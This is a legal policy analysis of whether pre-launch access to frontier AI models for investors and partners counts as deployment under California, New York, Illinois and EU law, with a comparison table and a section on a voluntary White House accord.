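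OpenAI could also point out that the report must include the model's release date, which suggests that legislators had a public launch in mind. This argument is weaker, because a report published in July could give a release date in September. But developers have a commercial reason to prefer that "release" means a public launch, since rivals would learn from an early report that a new model was coming. Developers may redact trade secrets but must publish the rest of the report.

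Installing a model on a partner's cloud before launch is harder to classify, because the definition of deployment includes "copying". The developer could argue that nobody will use the copy until launch. Renting Amazon's computers to train or store a model should not count as deployment if Amazon's staff cannot access the model.

A limited trial with real users almost certainly counts as deployment. If Microsoft repeated its 2022 test of GPT-4 in India with a new OpenAI model, OpenAI's report would be due by the time it supplied the model for the trial. The definition has no geographical limit, so it should not matter that the users were abroad. Microsoft might call the trial an evaluation, but it would mainly be evaluating its own chatbot. Members of Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to repair their own software, which also fits the definition even though the public had no access.

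The law may have a gap if a partner does more with a model than the developer agreed to. If OpenAI supplied a model only for testing and Microsoft offered it to customers without permission, OpenAI could say it had provided the model for evaluation. Microsoft did not train the model, so it might not owe a report either.

### What a developer owes when it deploys a model

Even if early access counts as a deployment, California law sets no minimum testing period. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer could publish it and hand over the model on the same day. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk here is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause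 more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

These large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If giving Microsoft a model counts as deployment, this review should happen before the handover, when Microsoft has not yet built anything that a fix would disrupt. That would protect the testing window more than the report would. However, developers write their own frameworks, so they largely decide how much testing the review needs.

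A developer must also produce a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model. If Microsoft began building with an early snapshot in July and OpenAI retrained the model before a September launch, OpenAI might have to produce two reports. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

A developer's own use of its model is not a deployment, but large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. The framework must also cover any decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the law does not define this word. They also found no way for the state to independently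 verify what developers tell it.

Microsoft appears to have rights to OpenAI's internal models, so use that would otherwise be internal could count as deployment. If OpenAI let Microsoft use a model it never meant to sell, it would probably have to publish a report on that model. Sharing only the methods used to train the model would not count as deployment, because the definition covers only the model itself. It is less clear whether it would count if Microsoft employees used an unreleased model while working inside OpenAI, but the exception for development should apply if they are helping to develop it.

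### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law, including the exception. The two states should therefore treat testing, product building and user trials the same way. The two laws also require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

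New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The fine alone would not make Anthropic hold back a model, though the publicity might.

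New York will also require a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded developer need only name owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would therefore have to name Microsoft, but Anthropic, which is now publicly traded, would not have to name Amazon or Google. Neither developer has to describe what access its investors get, though that information would be more useful for judging safety.

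Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a slightly wider exception than California's. Giving someone access to a model does not count as deploying it if the primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. The added word "researching" would clearly cover work like Microsoft's 2023 study of an early GPT-4, though California would probably count that as evaluation anyway. The word matters more if an investor studies a model to learn how to build a rival, because the investor is researching the model without trying to improve it or judge its safety. Using the model as a tool in some other research project should not qualify.

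Illinois will require developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers starting in January 2027, but will not require a safety framework or audits until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so these seem to be due from 2027. Until the framework duty begins, the reports may give Illinois little more than California and New York already require.

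The audits could eventually show how developers classify early access. Each large developer will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows the law's framework and reporting rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the findings. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, so Microsoft could not audit OpenAI and Amazon could not audit Anthropic. This restriction does not stop an investor's red team from testing a model.

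### What counts as the EU market

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can do this through an API, a download, a cloud service or another company's app. A summary of the Commission's examples by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), also lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure.

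On that reading, OpenAI might place a model on the EU market by giving a copy to Microsoft engineers in Dublin. Giving the copy to engineers in Seattle or running a trial in India would not count, because both places are outside the EU. A trial in France very probably would, even with only a few hundred users.

The law also excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping" before placing them on the market. A developer could argue that its investor's unfinished product is a prototype. But the exclusion ends once the model is on the market, and supplying it to another company may be enough to put it there. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about which rule applies first.

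Whether early access counts as a release matters less for the developer's continuing duties. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must assess and reduce its risks from then on, with more thorough checks before key decisions. Giving the model to an investor could well be a key decision. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission could therefore know about a model months before any investor receives it.

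Kwon and Casper explain that under the Commission's voluntary code of practice, the developer completes a detailed safety document, the Model Report, when it places the model on the market. For internal models, the main document is the developer's general safety framework. European rules may therefore require safety work before an investor in the United States gets a model, but they do not require the full report by then.

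It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers a developer's internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that internal use can count as "putting into service", a term that includes supplying a system for one's own use. The Commission takes a middle position, treating a model as on the market if a company uses it in an internal process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. For example, if Microsoft used an unreleased model to rank search results for Europeans, the model could count as on the market even though nobody outside the company had prompted it.

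Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### Does the investor take on duties of its own?

An investor that only resells a model normally does not have to produce a safety report under the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, license, host or build on others' models are not frontier developers in New York. California defines the term similarly, so the result should be the same there.

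Some investors also train large models, so they may be frontier developers themselves. In California and New York, a frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model", and the wording does not limit this duty to the developer's own models. If Google has trained a Gemini model above the laws' threshold, a literal reading might require it to publish a report when it starts selling a new Claude model. Legislators probably did not intend this, since Google would have to summarise risk assessments that Anthropic had done. A court would more likely limit the duty to the company that trained the model.

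Modifying a model rarely makes an investor responsible for it. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. An investor that lightly fine-tuned an OpenAI model would fall far short of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Illinois's definition doesn't specify the company's own computing, so someone could argue that the original training counts towards the investor's total. That reading would regulate almost any fine-tuning of a frontier model, which legislators probably didn't intend.

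In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, Microsoft would have to use more than 10²⁶, which would also meet California's threshold. If it did, the Commission would limit its ordinary documentation duties to the changes it made, but it would have to notify the Commission if the model was among the most capable. These thresholds are a poor guide to danger because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

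An investor that puts a model in its own product takes on some duties in the EU. In an example from CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company builds another developer's model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand. The company is then the chatbot's provider, and the model inside also counts as being on the market. If Microsoft tried an unreleased OpenAI model in Copilot with European users, both companies could have obligations from the first day of the trial.

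### The laws compared

The table shows whether the developer's release report is due by the time each activity begins. "Clear" means the answer follows directly from the law's wording. "Untested" means it depends on an interpretation that no regulator or court appears to have confirmed. The courts could still disagree with any view the Commission has given.

| Activity before public launch | California and New York | Illinois | EU |
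|---|---|---|---|
| **Investor's red team tests the model** | No (clear) | No (clear) | Probably not (untested) |
| **Investor's researchers study the model** | Probably not (untested) | No (clear) | Probably not (untested) |
| **Investor installs the model for launch day** | Uncertain (untested) | Uncertain (untested) | Possibly, if the copy is in the EU (untested) |
| **Investor builds an unreleased product** | Probably (untested) | Probably (untested) | Possibly, if the work is in the EU (untested) |
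| **Investor tries the model on real users** | Very probably (untested) | Very probably (untested) | Yes for users in the EU (Commission's view) |
| **Developer uses the model internally** | No, but the state gets confidential summaries (clear) | No, but the state gets confidential summaries (clear) | Yes for some essential services (Commission's view); otherwise untested |

### The White House Accord

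The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The list includes two of Anthropic's investors, Google and Nvidia, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

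The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

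None of these layers specifically addresses sharing an unreleased model with a partner. The January standards could apply, since a company's controls ought to cover who receives its models. The government testing scheme that Trump ordered in June is more relevant to timing, because it gives officials access before partners, but it is also voluntary.

The missing signatures also limit what auditors can learn. An auditor at OpenAI could check when OpenAI sent a model to Microsoft and which tests OpenAI had finished by then. But Microsoft has not promised under the Accord to let an auditor see what it did with the model afterwards.
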